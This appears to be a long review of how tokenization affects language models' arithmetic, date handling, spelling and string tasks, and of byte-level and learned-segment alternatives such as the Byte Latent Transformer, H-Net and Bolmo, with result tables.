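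Singh and Strouse tested OpenAI's March 2023 models on adding two numbers of seven to nine digits, after showing them eight worked examples. They wrote the numbers with commas to make the tokenizer group the digits from the right.

| Model | Groups from the left (%) | Groups from the right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4 | 84.4 | 98.9 |

Other separators, such as # or a space, worked about as well as commas in the same places, so the commas' familiarity probably doesn't explain the improvement. Extra tokens in which to compute probably don't explain it either, because separators that grouped digits from the left did not help, and neither did extra spaces around the plus and equals signs.

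In a larger set of addition problems, with digits grouped into tokens from the left, GPT-3.5 got 94% right when the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, and 8.25% when it had more digits than either. In nearly all the failures on these longer answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth, which begins the second token, was wrong. This pattern suggests that the model used a systematic method that failed at one point.

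The explanation that the groups don't line up is slightly too simple, because the easier sums included pairs whose groups don't line up either, such as a seven-digit and an eight-digit number. GPT-3.5 seems to have handled these sums as long as the answer lined up with one of the two numbers.

GPT-3.5 could regroup the digits itself. When the worked examples rewrote each sum with commas before solving it, the model did the same and did almost as well as when the sum already had commas. Asking only for an answer with commas helped much less. The gap between grouping digits from the left and from the right narrowed from 22 points in GPT-3.5 to 14 in GPT-4, which uses the same tokenizer, and narrowed further in GPT-4's June 2023 version. It grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is smaller. So the loss depends on model size and training, but it persisted in Llama 3.1 8B,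 which did nearly twice as well with groups from the right as with groups from the left in Zheng and colleagues' test.

### Single digits, groups and whole numbers

Single-digit tokens avoid the alignment problem and also let a model work out an answer in stages. According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a model that writes an answer as one token has to solve the whole sum in one pass through its layers, while a model that writes single digits can leave the later digits for later passes. This would explain why the form of the answer mattered more than the form of the question in the small models that Baeumel and colleagues studied.

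Carrying is still hard when each digit is its own token. In 347 + 253 = 600, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry that starts in the last column. Baeumel and colleagues avoided this by writing numbers backwards, so that 347 became 743 and each digit of the answer depended only on columns the model had already reached. Numbers in ordinary text aren't reversed, so a model with single-digit tokens still has to look ahead.

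*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares these options in small models trained from scratch. Single digits outperformed groups of three but used the most tokens. A scheme that gives each number one token, with a vector built from its value, was nearly perfect at comparing numbers and at single calculations. It was worse than both multi-token schemes at finding the mean of several numbers, perhaps because it has to do the whole computation in one step.

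Giving each number its own token fails if that token is just another vocabulary entry. In a six-digit addition experiment in *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a model that split numbers into groups of three digits learned vectors from which a simple classifier could tell whether a number was even and what its last digit was. A model that had single tokens for most six-digit numbers learned no such structure. A model sees each of the 900,000 six-digit numbers rarely, so it has little chance to learn how they are related.

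### Dates

Grouping digits in threes also breaks up dates written without separators. It cuts 20250312 into 202·503·12, so the middle token joins the last digit of the year to the month. In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) scored how badly tokenizers break up dates and found that models tended to answer questions about dates less accurately when the breakup was worse. The correlation was −0.61 across six models and four historical periods, and −0.42 across six date formats.

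These correlations are weak evidence that the token splits cause the errors. The models differ in size and training, and the present-day dates they handled best are also the most common in training text. The score is questionable too. Under it, splitting a date into single digits, as Qwen and Gemma do, counts as worse than GPT-4o's 102·716·06 for 27 October 1606, even though single digits never mix the month with the day or the day with the year.

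A comparison within one model is more useful. GPT-4o-mini got 71.2% right when dates had slashes between day, month and year, and 61.2% when they had the same order but no slashes. Some of this difference would remain with any tokenizer, because dates without slashes are rarer and harder to read.

Bhatia and colleagues also argue that larger models put the pieces of a date back together in earlier layers. They tested whether a simple classifier could tell if two differently written dates were the same. For dates from 1600 to 2010, it could do so from the 12th layer of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, halfway through, and from the 4th layer of the 7-billion-parameter one. But this pattern disappeared for dates from 2010 to 2025. The classifier never succeeded on the smallest model, and on the other three it first succeeded between 57% and 61% of the way through their layers.

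*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 20 models and five languages, with 15,000 questions that the models answered without writing out their reasoning. In languages with little training text, such as Hausa, the stronger predictor of errors was how badly the tokenizer broke up the dates. Gemma 3, for example, cuts the Hausa word for October into O·kt·oba. In English, German and Chinese, models often handled dates split into single digits well, and the better predictor was whether a model's vectors for successive years lay in order along a line.

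This again mixes the effect of the tokenizer with the effect of the amount of training text, since the researchers' reference corpus has 300 gigabytes of English and 0.3 gigabytes of Hausa. Neither factor explains why GPT-4o scored 71.3% in Arabic and 54.3% in English.

### Separators in code

Programs often search for a short string inside a longer one, but the short string's tokens may not appear in the longer one even when its characters do. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) gives an example with the separator "-.", which is token 14863 when it stands alone. The separator occurs twice in "a-.-.b", but the tokenizer cuts that string into a·-·.-·.·b, which does not contain token 14863. The model failed to split the string at the separator.

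Rahmani studied a code world model, a language model trained to predict the value of each variable after every line of a program. It correctly predicted the outputs of 85% of 800 short Python programs. Strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. To check whether strings were the cause, Rahmani tested the model on nested simple functions. With seven other types of data, such as lists and sets, the model was right every time at five levels of nesting, though there were only ten tests per type. With strings, it was right 75% of the time at two levels, 58% at three, 39% at four and 25% at five.

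Small errors adding up can't explain this drop. The model averaged 95.3% accuracy on single string functions, so it should get five in a row right about 79% of the time if the errors were independent. Hidden intermediate values explain little of the drop either. When Rahmani rewrote the failed programs with each step on its own line, accuracy rose by only 3 to 5 points.

Rahmani attributes the failures to the tokenizer, because each function can change how the whole string is cut into tokens. This is plausible, but no experiment in the study changed the tokenizer or the cuts. One example also doesn't fit the simplest version of this explanation. The model had to find "B" with a space on each side in a text that contains "BaB" with spaces around it. The first token of the pattern is missing from the text, so a model that searched for matching tokens would correctly report no match, but the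 tested model reported a match at position 1. Nested functions also produce odder strings than lists of numbers, and a model may have seen few like them. To separate these causes, a researcher could run the same tests with every character of the string as its own token.

### Written steps, tools and digit rules

Most of the remedies that worked did not change the tokenizer. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) has ten tasks that depend on single characters but need little other reasoning. As in the African exam study, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 read the same tokens, so any difference between them comes from R1's further training and written reasoning.

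| Task | V3 (%) | R1 (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Tokens written, V3 | Tokens written, R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out a text from a log of key presses | 0 | 94 | 100 | 21 | 2,102 |
| Mask phone, card and identity numbers | 54 | 96 | 98 | 241 | 3,216 |
| Answer questions about a Sokoban map | 79 | 99 | 98 | 331 | 1,478 |
| Write or read text in cipher | 30 | 43 | 40 | 814 | 14,971 |

The token counts for key presses also include the reverse task, writing the log for a given text. R1 often spells the text out character by character, which turns letters hidden inside tokens into separate tokens it can count. R1 and GPT-5 came closer to solving the ciphers than their scores suggest, because an answer with a single wrong letter counts as a miss. Their answers were on average 96% similar to the correct text.

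The gain from step-by-step reasoning depends on how much a model may write. OpenAI's o4-mini found diagonal lines on the board of Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, 97% of the time at high reasoning effort and 42% at low effort. The gain also depends on the model, and spelling a word out helps only if the model can spell it correctly. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained on R1's reasoning did worse than the ordinary Qwen on most tasks. On tasks that convert DNA, RNA and protein sequences, it improved up to about 2,000 tokens of reasoning and then got worse.

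GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and stronger reasoning models have since replaced it, so current models probably make fewer of these mistakes when they can write out their steps. But a correct answer to the *strawberry* question is poor evidence of spelling ability. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports signs that developers trained recent models on that question. In November 2025, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 answered it correctly but made errors on slight variants. These were a few chosen examples, so they show that the errors still happened but not how often.

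A model can also use tools, since a one-line program can count letters perfectly, but it still has to copy the string into the program and write the right instructions. In *StringLLM* (2024), three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters wrote code to answer questions about strings, and they got only 14% to 22% right on random strings. Fine-tuning on such questions raised their average accuracy across three kinds of string by 39 to 57 percentage points.

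Changes in how tokenizers split numbers can't explain much of the progress in arithmetic, because companies have not all moved in the same direction. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models split numbers into single digits, while OpenAI's latest open models still have tokens for all numbers of one to three digits. Meta's Llama models switched from single digits to groups of up to three.

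Most of the failures at spelling and arithmetic therefore look like training artefacts, since models with the same tokenizer overcame them with more training, a larger size or written intermediate steps. For now, the tokenizer still creates extra work. R1 wrote about a hundred times as many tokens as V3 to handle the key presses. Results from the module by Cosma and colleagues suggest that a model could access the letters without writing them out, but they tested it only in small models.

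The failures are also a poor guide to how well a model reasons. Fine-tuning the models in *StringLLM* changed their average scores on three general benchmarks by between −1.4 and +0.5 points, and Lopardo and colleagues found that spelling ability was a weak indicator of small models' other abilities. A reading error can also be mistaken for bad reasoning. V3 got a fifth of the questions wrong when asked only what was on a Sokoban map. A planning test that uses such maps would count some of those misreadings as bad plans.

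## Models that read bytes or learn their own segments

If a fixed vocabulary causes a fault, a model without a fixed vocabulary should not have it. Several groups have built models that read raw bytes instead, and most of these models group the bytes into segments as they go. If the fault persists in them, it must have another cause, such as too little training text, but if it disappears, the vocabulary may still not have been the cause, because these models also differ from subword models in their architecture and in where they use computation.

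### Why plain bytes cost so much

An ordinary transformer that reads single bytes needs 4,400 tokens for a text that takes 1,000 subword tokens averaging 4.4 bytes. More efficient attention doesn't solve this problem, because most of the computation in a large model happens in the feed-forward layers, which also run on every byte, as Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) point out in *Byte Latent Transformer*.

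A byte-level transformer therefore has to be much smaller than a subword model to use the same computation per byte of text. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* compares a subword model with 760 million parameters and a byte model with 210 million, matched in this way. The subword model averaged 53.3% on seven benchmarks and the byte model 44.1%. A byte model with more than twice the computation reached only 44.3%.

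The subword model also had the better bits per byte, at 0.756 against 0.859, but this measure favours subword models even before training. An untrained byte model scores 8, while an untrained subword model with 128,000 vocabulary entries and 4.4 bytes per token scores 3.9. Bits per byte also correlated only weakly with accuracy on four benchmarks, from +0.02 to −0.30, when Schaeffer and Koyejo compared one network trained with 85 tokenizers. Benchmark scores are therefore better evidence of whether reading bytes helps.

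### Patches that depend on the next byte

The Byte Latent Transformer, which Pagnoni and colleagues built at Meta, avoids most of the extra computation of reading bytes by running its largest part once per group of bytes, called a patch. There is no fixed list of patches, and their boundaries depend on how hard the next byte is to predict. After "Who composed the Magic Flute?" the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but after *M* the rest of *Mozart* is easy and needs little computation.

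The measure of difficulty is entropy:

H = −(sum of p × log₂ p over the 256 possible next bytes)

If one byte is certain, H is 0, and if eight bytes are equally likely, H is 3 bits. The model processes a text in five steps:

1. A small byte-level language model with 100 million parameters calculates H at every byte.
2. A new patch begins wherever H exceeds a threshold or, in another version, wherever H rises sharply from one byte to the next.
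3. A light encoder combines the bytes of each patch into one vector. It also uses stored vectors for strings of three to eight bytes.
4. A large transformer processes the patch vectors.
5. A light decoder turns the result into bytes, one at a time.

Suppose that in "drink water" H is 3 bits at *d* and *w*, 1.2 bits at the first *r* and at *a*, and below 1 everywhere else. A threshold of 2 gives the patches "drink " and "water". A threshold of 1 gives "d", "rink ", "w" and "ater". Lowering the threshold creates more patches, which increases the computation for the same text.

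Since H depends on everything before it, the same string can get different patches in different places. For example, a phrase that recurs in the answer options of an exam question gets many short patches the first time and a few long ones afterwards. Pagnoni and colleagues thought this might hurt reasoning, so in their main run they restarted the entropy calculation at every line break.

Researchers trained a byte model with 8 billion parameters on 4.5 trillion bytes of text, and an ordinary transformer with Llama 3's tokenizer on the same text, using the same amount of computation. The byte model averaged 61.1% on seven benchmarks and the subword model 60.0%. This was the first time a byte-level model had matched a subword model at that scale. The comparison was not quite even, though, because the researchers lowered the byte model's entropy threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 for the tests, which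 raised its scores but made it take more steps.

Byte models can also use longer patches without a larger vocabulary. A 6.6-billion-parameter byte model with patches averaging 8 bytes uses the same amount of computation per byte of text as a 3.9-billion-parameter model with Llama 3's tokenizer. The subword model predicted text better early in training, but the byte model overtook it after about 1 trillion bytes of training text.

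### Boundaries learned with the model

The Byte Latent Transformer still takes its boundaries from a separate model. H-Net, the architecture in *Dynamic Chunking*, learns them along with everything else:

1. An encoder produces one vector for each byte.
2. H-Net compares each vector with the one before and calculates p = (1 − similarity) ÷ 2, where similarity runs from −1 to 1. A new segment begins wherever p is at least 0.5.
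3. Only the vectors at the boundaries go on to the main network.
4. A decoder spreads the main network's output back over the bytes and predicts the next one.

Step 2 is hard to train because a small change in the model's weights usually moves no boundary, so the prediction error doesn't show which way to adjust them. H-Net gets around this by blending the output for each segment with the output for the segment before it. If p is 0.8, the blend is 80% the current segment's output and 20% the previous one's. A slight change in p then slightly changes the prediction, so training can adjust p in the direction that reduces the error. A penalty keeps the average segment near a chosen length. Without it, the model could make every byte a segment, which would save no computation, or merge so many bytes that it lost information.

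The main network can itself be an H-Net, which gives two levels of segments. The models below had the same computation per byte and the same English training text, about 100 billion tokens:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Bytes per segment | BPB | Seven benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 tokenizer | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.730 | 55.5 |
| Segments that end at spaces | 1.6 | 6.0 | 0.726 | 57.1 |
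| H-Net, one level | 1.3 | 4.7 | 0.728 | 56.2 |
| H-Net, two levels | 1.6 | 6.9 | 0.715 | 58.2 |

The one-level version of H-Net learned to split text mostly at spaces, and it did no better than a model built to always do so. Learned boundaries therefore add little in English until there are two levels. The advantage of two levels was larger in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. H-Net scored 66.3% on a Chinese test of working out what a pronoun refers to, against 59.9% for a subword model with Llama 3's tokenizer. H-Net predicted computer code better than the subword model but no better than the model that splits at spaces.

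### What goes away with the vocabulary

Spelling is the clearest case. Pagnoni and colleagues tested both of their 8-billion-parameter models on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and editing tasks, and on HellaSwag with added noise such as random capitals and missing letters. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most likely ending for a passage. They also compared their models with Llama 3.1, which was trained on sixteen times as much text.

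| Task | Subword model (%) | Byte Latent Transformer (%) | Llama 3.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell a word out | 1.1 | 99.9 | not given |
| Join letters into a word | 30.1 | 99.9 | 3.6 |
| Replace a letter | 0.4 | 48.7 | 1.2 |
| Swap two letters | 2.6 | 11.5 | 2.4 |
| Delete a letter | 34.6 | 35.9 | 34.3 |
| Delete a word | 75.5 | 56.1 | 84.5 |
| HellaSwag, clean | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, noisy | 56.9 | 64.3 | 64.3 |

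Reading bytes made it easy to spell words but did not help with deleting a letter, and it made deleting a word harder. The subword models probably know more than their scores show. On the task of choosing which of two words is spelled more like a third, Llama 3.1 scored 0% where guessing would give 50%, so it must have failed to answer in the expected form.

Wang and colleagues found a larger advantage for byte models on CUTE. Their byte models scored at least 99% at every size, while their subword models' scores rose from 70% at 200 million parameters to 81% at 3 billion. The test conditions evidently differed, since Pagnoni's much larger subword model averaged only 27.5%.

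However, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, tested three byte-level models that other groups had trained from scratch, including a Byte Latent Transformer. These averaged 47% to 49% on two benchmarks of character knowledge, while Olmo 3, a subword model of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI, averaged 56%. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that Olmo 3 did better because it had learned from much more text. A vocabulary thus makes spelling harder to learn, but more training can make up some of the loss. A training artefact would behave this way, and the small subword models that Cosma and colleagues trained also succeeded, though late.

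Robustness to noise follows the same pattern. The Byte Latent Transformer beat the subword model trained on the same text, but Llama 3.1, which was trained on more text, did equally well. H-Net averaged 40.9% on noisy HellaSwag passages and its subword counterpart averaged 32.3%, but both scored about 31% when the noise put a space between all the letters. A plain byte transformer did no better than a subword model on the noisy passages, and ByT5's byte-level tokenizer was only slightly more robust than average among the matched models. A model's architecture seems to affect robustness at least as much as whether it reads bytes.

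The gaps between languages mostly remained. Pagnoni and colleagues had both models translate FLORES sentences into English and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Language | Subword model | Byte Latent Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| German | 41.3 | 42.0 |
| Swahili | 10.1 | 12.0 |
| Bengali | 4.7 | 12.7 |
| Georgian | 1.7 | 7.4 |
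| Amharic | 1.3 | 3.1 |

The byte model was better at translating into English from most of the 27 languages, and some of the relative gains are large. But the gap between German and Amharic is 40 points with the vocabulary and 39 without it. The byte model was worse at translating from English into several languages, including Thai (7.7 against 10.5) and Vietnamese (23.7 against 28.4). Llama 3's tokenizer can explain only a small part of the differences between languages. Scarce training text is the obvious explanation for the rest, as it was for the exam scores in African languages.

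### Segments that nobody asked for

Even a byte model with no patches or boundary rules learns to segment its text. Wang and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter byte transformer copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the words, which suggests that the model had gathered each word's information there. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar pattern in subword models, which combine information from the pieces of a split word at its last piece.

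Attention patterns alone don't prove that the model uses these positions, so Wang and colleagues made seven of its 28 layers work on averages of about four bytes, without any further training. Scores stayed close to normal when these were the late layers, 21 to 27. The same change badly damaged the subword model's performance almost wherever they applied it.

Language models therefore learn to segment text with or without a tokenizer. A tokenizer fixes the segments in advance, and the model has to undo any bad ones. A byte model has to find its own segments, which takes more computation. If a subword model misinterprets a word because the word's pieces also occur in other words, a byte model could have similar trouble with shared letters. Haslett's tests of word meaning would show whether this happens, but nobody seems to have run them on byte models.

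### How long the segments are in different languages

UTF-8 still gives Hindi two to three times as many bytes as English for the same content. Whether Hindi also gets more segments depends on their length, and the formula has the same form as the one for token premiums:

segment premium = byte premium × (bytes per segment in English ÷ bytes per segment in Hindi)

If segments have the same number of bytes in every language, languages that need more bytes per sentence also need proportionally more segments. H-Net's penalty encourages equal lengths because it sets a target in bytes. With a target of 9 bytes, separately trained two-level H-Nets averaged 6.9 bytes per segment in English, 5.8 in Chinese and 7.2 in code. This causes no trouble for Chinese, which needs few bytes per sentence. An average FLORES sentence would make about 21 segments in Chinese, but 52 in Bengali if Bengali segments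 were as long as the English ones. Bengali segments would have to be more than twice that long to match the Chinese count.

Entropy patching could handle this better, because a good entropy model would rarely start a patch at the predictable bytes that make up most of Burmese text. But the entropy model learns from the same text as the large model, and where that text contains little Burmese, the entropy model would be unsure of more bytes and start more patches. Scarce data would then increase the compute a language needs, as it does when a vocabulary has few entries for that language. Pagnoni and colleagues report patch lengths only for their training mixture as a whole, so it isn't known which effect is stronger.

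If patches held the same content in every language, only a small part of the byte premium would carry over to computation. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the parts that run on every byte have about 240 million parameters, and the part that runs on every patch has 6.4 billion. If computation is roughly proportional to parameters, an English patch of 4.5 bytes takes 6.4 + 4.5 × 0.24 = 7.5 units. A Hindi patch with the same content and a byte premium of 2.4 would have 10.8 bytes and take 9.0 units, or 20% more.

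Minixhofer and colleagues also leave open how far learned segments can offset UTF-8's bias towards the Latin alphabet. They suggest replacing UTF-8 in models that learn segments with fairer starting units, such as Land and Arnett's two-token encoding.

Experiments with very small models show that the best segment length varies by language. In *The Learning Dynamics of Subword Segmentation for Morphologically Diverse Languages*, Meyer and Buys (2025) trained models on English and two related South African languages, Setswana and isiXhosa. The models sum over all possible ways of cutting each word and so learn which cuts predict text best. "I don't know" is three words in Setswana, *ga ke itse*, and one in isiXhosa, *andazi*. The number of pieces per word settled early in Setswana and English but kept changing for much longer in isiXhosa. The isiXhosa model scored about 6 BLEU points higher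 than models with fixed tokenizers at writing sentences from tables of facts.

The method has helped less in English. In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, Meyer (2026) trained two kinds of model on 100 million words, each with and without learned segments, and tested them on grammar and basic knowledge. Guessing scores 42.9% on these tests. Learned segments raised the score of a model that fills in masked words from 49.4% to 53.7%, but raised a GPT-2-style model's score only from 50.6% to 50.8%. The versions that learned their segments also had extra components, which may account for some of the gain. With 10 million words of training text, the differences were under one percentage point.

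### Giving a trained model a different tokenizer

The converse experiment changes a trained model's tokenizer. If the model's knowledge depended on its vocabulary, this change should erase most of that knowledge.

The main obstacle is that a new token has no vector. Older methods use a rule to estimate one, for instance from the vectors of similar tokens in the old vocabulary. Zero-shot tokenizer transfer uses a separately trained network to predict the vectors, so the language model needs no further training. More recent methods train the converted model to imitate the original model's predictions. Minixhofer and colleagues moved a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to vocabularies with tokens that span several words, and it kept most of its accuracy. Enlarging the vocabulary stopped saving computation somewhere between 200,000 and 400,000 entries, because the model has to score every entry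 each time it writes a token.

Converting an existing model to read bytes is a harder test. Pagnoni and colleagues put the main layers of Llama 3.1 8B inside a Byte Latent Transformer and trained it on 220 billion tokens' worth of text. It scored 63.7% on MMLU, an exam benchmark, compared with 66.3% for the original and 25.2% for a byte model given the same training from scratch. The losses were larger for other abilities. On easy science questions, its score was 66.6%, compared with 83.4% for the original.

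Bolmo, from Minixhofer and colleagues, loses less. They replaced Olmo 3 7B's vocabulary with a small encoder, a decoder and a component that predicts segment boundaries. They first froze Olmo's own layers and trained the new parts to imitate the original on 9.8 billion tokens, then trained everything together on 39.3 billion, less than 1% of a normal pretraining budget.

The boundary predictor learned to place boundaries where Olmo's tokenizer would, but it needed to look one byte ahead to do so accurately. If a vocabulary contains both *kin* and *king*, the bytes up to the *n* don't determine whether the token is complete. Earlier byte models predicted boundaries without seeing the next byte. With that extra byte, the predictor agreed with the tokenizer more than 99% of the time.

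| Average score (%) | Olmo 3 7B, subwords | Bolmo 7B, converted | Byte Latent Transformer 7B, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character knowledge | 56.0 | 75.1 | 49.3 |
| Code | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.6 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 | 15.7 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 65.5 | 49.0 |
| Multiple choice, other | 77.7 | 75.8 | 56.6 |

Bolmo kept nearly all of Olmo 3's abilities except some mathematics. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the extra training, which also hurt Olmo 3 when they continued training it with its own tokenizer. Part of Bolmo's gain in character knowledge comes from 75 million tokens of spelling exercises in the training mixture. The conversion also helped, since Olmo 3 still did worse than Bolmo after training on the same mixture.

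Bolmo is a poor test of removing the tokenizer, though, because it keeps much of the old one. Its patches imitate Olmo's tokens, and its encoder adds to each byte the stored vector of the longest vocabulary entry that ends at that byte. The researchers say a larger encoder could replace these stored vectors.

Bolmo is much better evidence that a model's abilities don't depend on its input format. In one experiment, researchers took the difference between Olmo 3's weights before and after instruction training and added it to Bolmo's weights. Without any further training, Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the instruction-trained Olmo's 66.9%. The skill evidently developed in layers that work the same way whether their input comes from a vocabulary or from bytes.

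*Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) trains a 1-billion-parameter byte model to imitate a subword teacher. The byte model needs about 31% more computation than a subword student on the same text but eventually overtakes it. *KazByte* (2026) applies a byte-level adapter to Alibaba's Qwen models for Kazakh, a language for which companies would rarely train a large model from scratch.

### Why most leading models still use subwords

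In December 2025 Minixhofer and colleagues wrote that all leading language models still relied on subword tokenization. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 still had a subword vocabulary when Silfverström counted its tokens in November 2026.

The Allen Institute group, which develops both byte and subword models, says that researchers usually train a new byte model from scratch and compare it with a subword model also trained from scratch. Meanwhile, the companies with the best subword models keep improving their data, architectures and later training, and a byte project can't keep up without a very large investment. Bolmo inherits those improvements, which explains why it beats byte models trained from scratch by such wide margins.

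Speed is another obstacle. H-Net can take up to twice as long to train as an ordinary transformer that needs the same amount of computation in theory, because current software and hardware suit models that do the same work for every token. Serving many users at once is also harder when their texts produce different numbers of patches. When each model handles a single request and Bolmo's patches are as long as Olmo 3's tokens, Bolmo generates about 125 bytes a second and Olmo 3 generates 150. Bolmo becomes faster at about 6.6 bytes per patch.

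Some of this lost speed is probably recoverable. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts several bytes at once. Wang and colleagues tried speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a large one only checks it. Their byte model accepted 3.4 times as many drafted tokens as the subword model, but a subword holds about four bytes, so the amount of text accepted per check was roughly the same.
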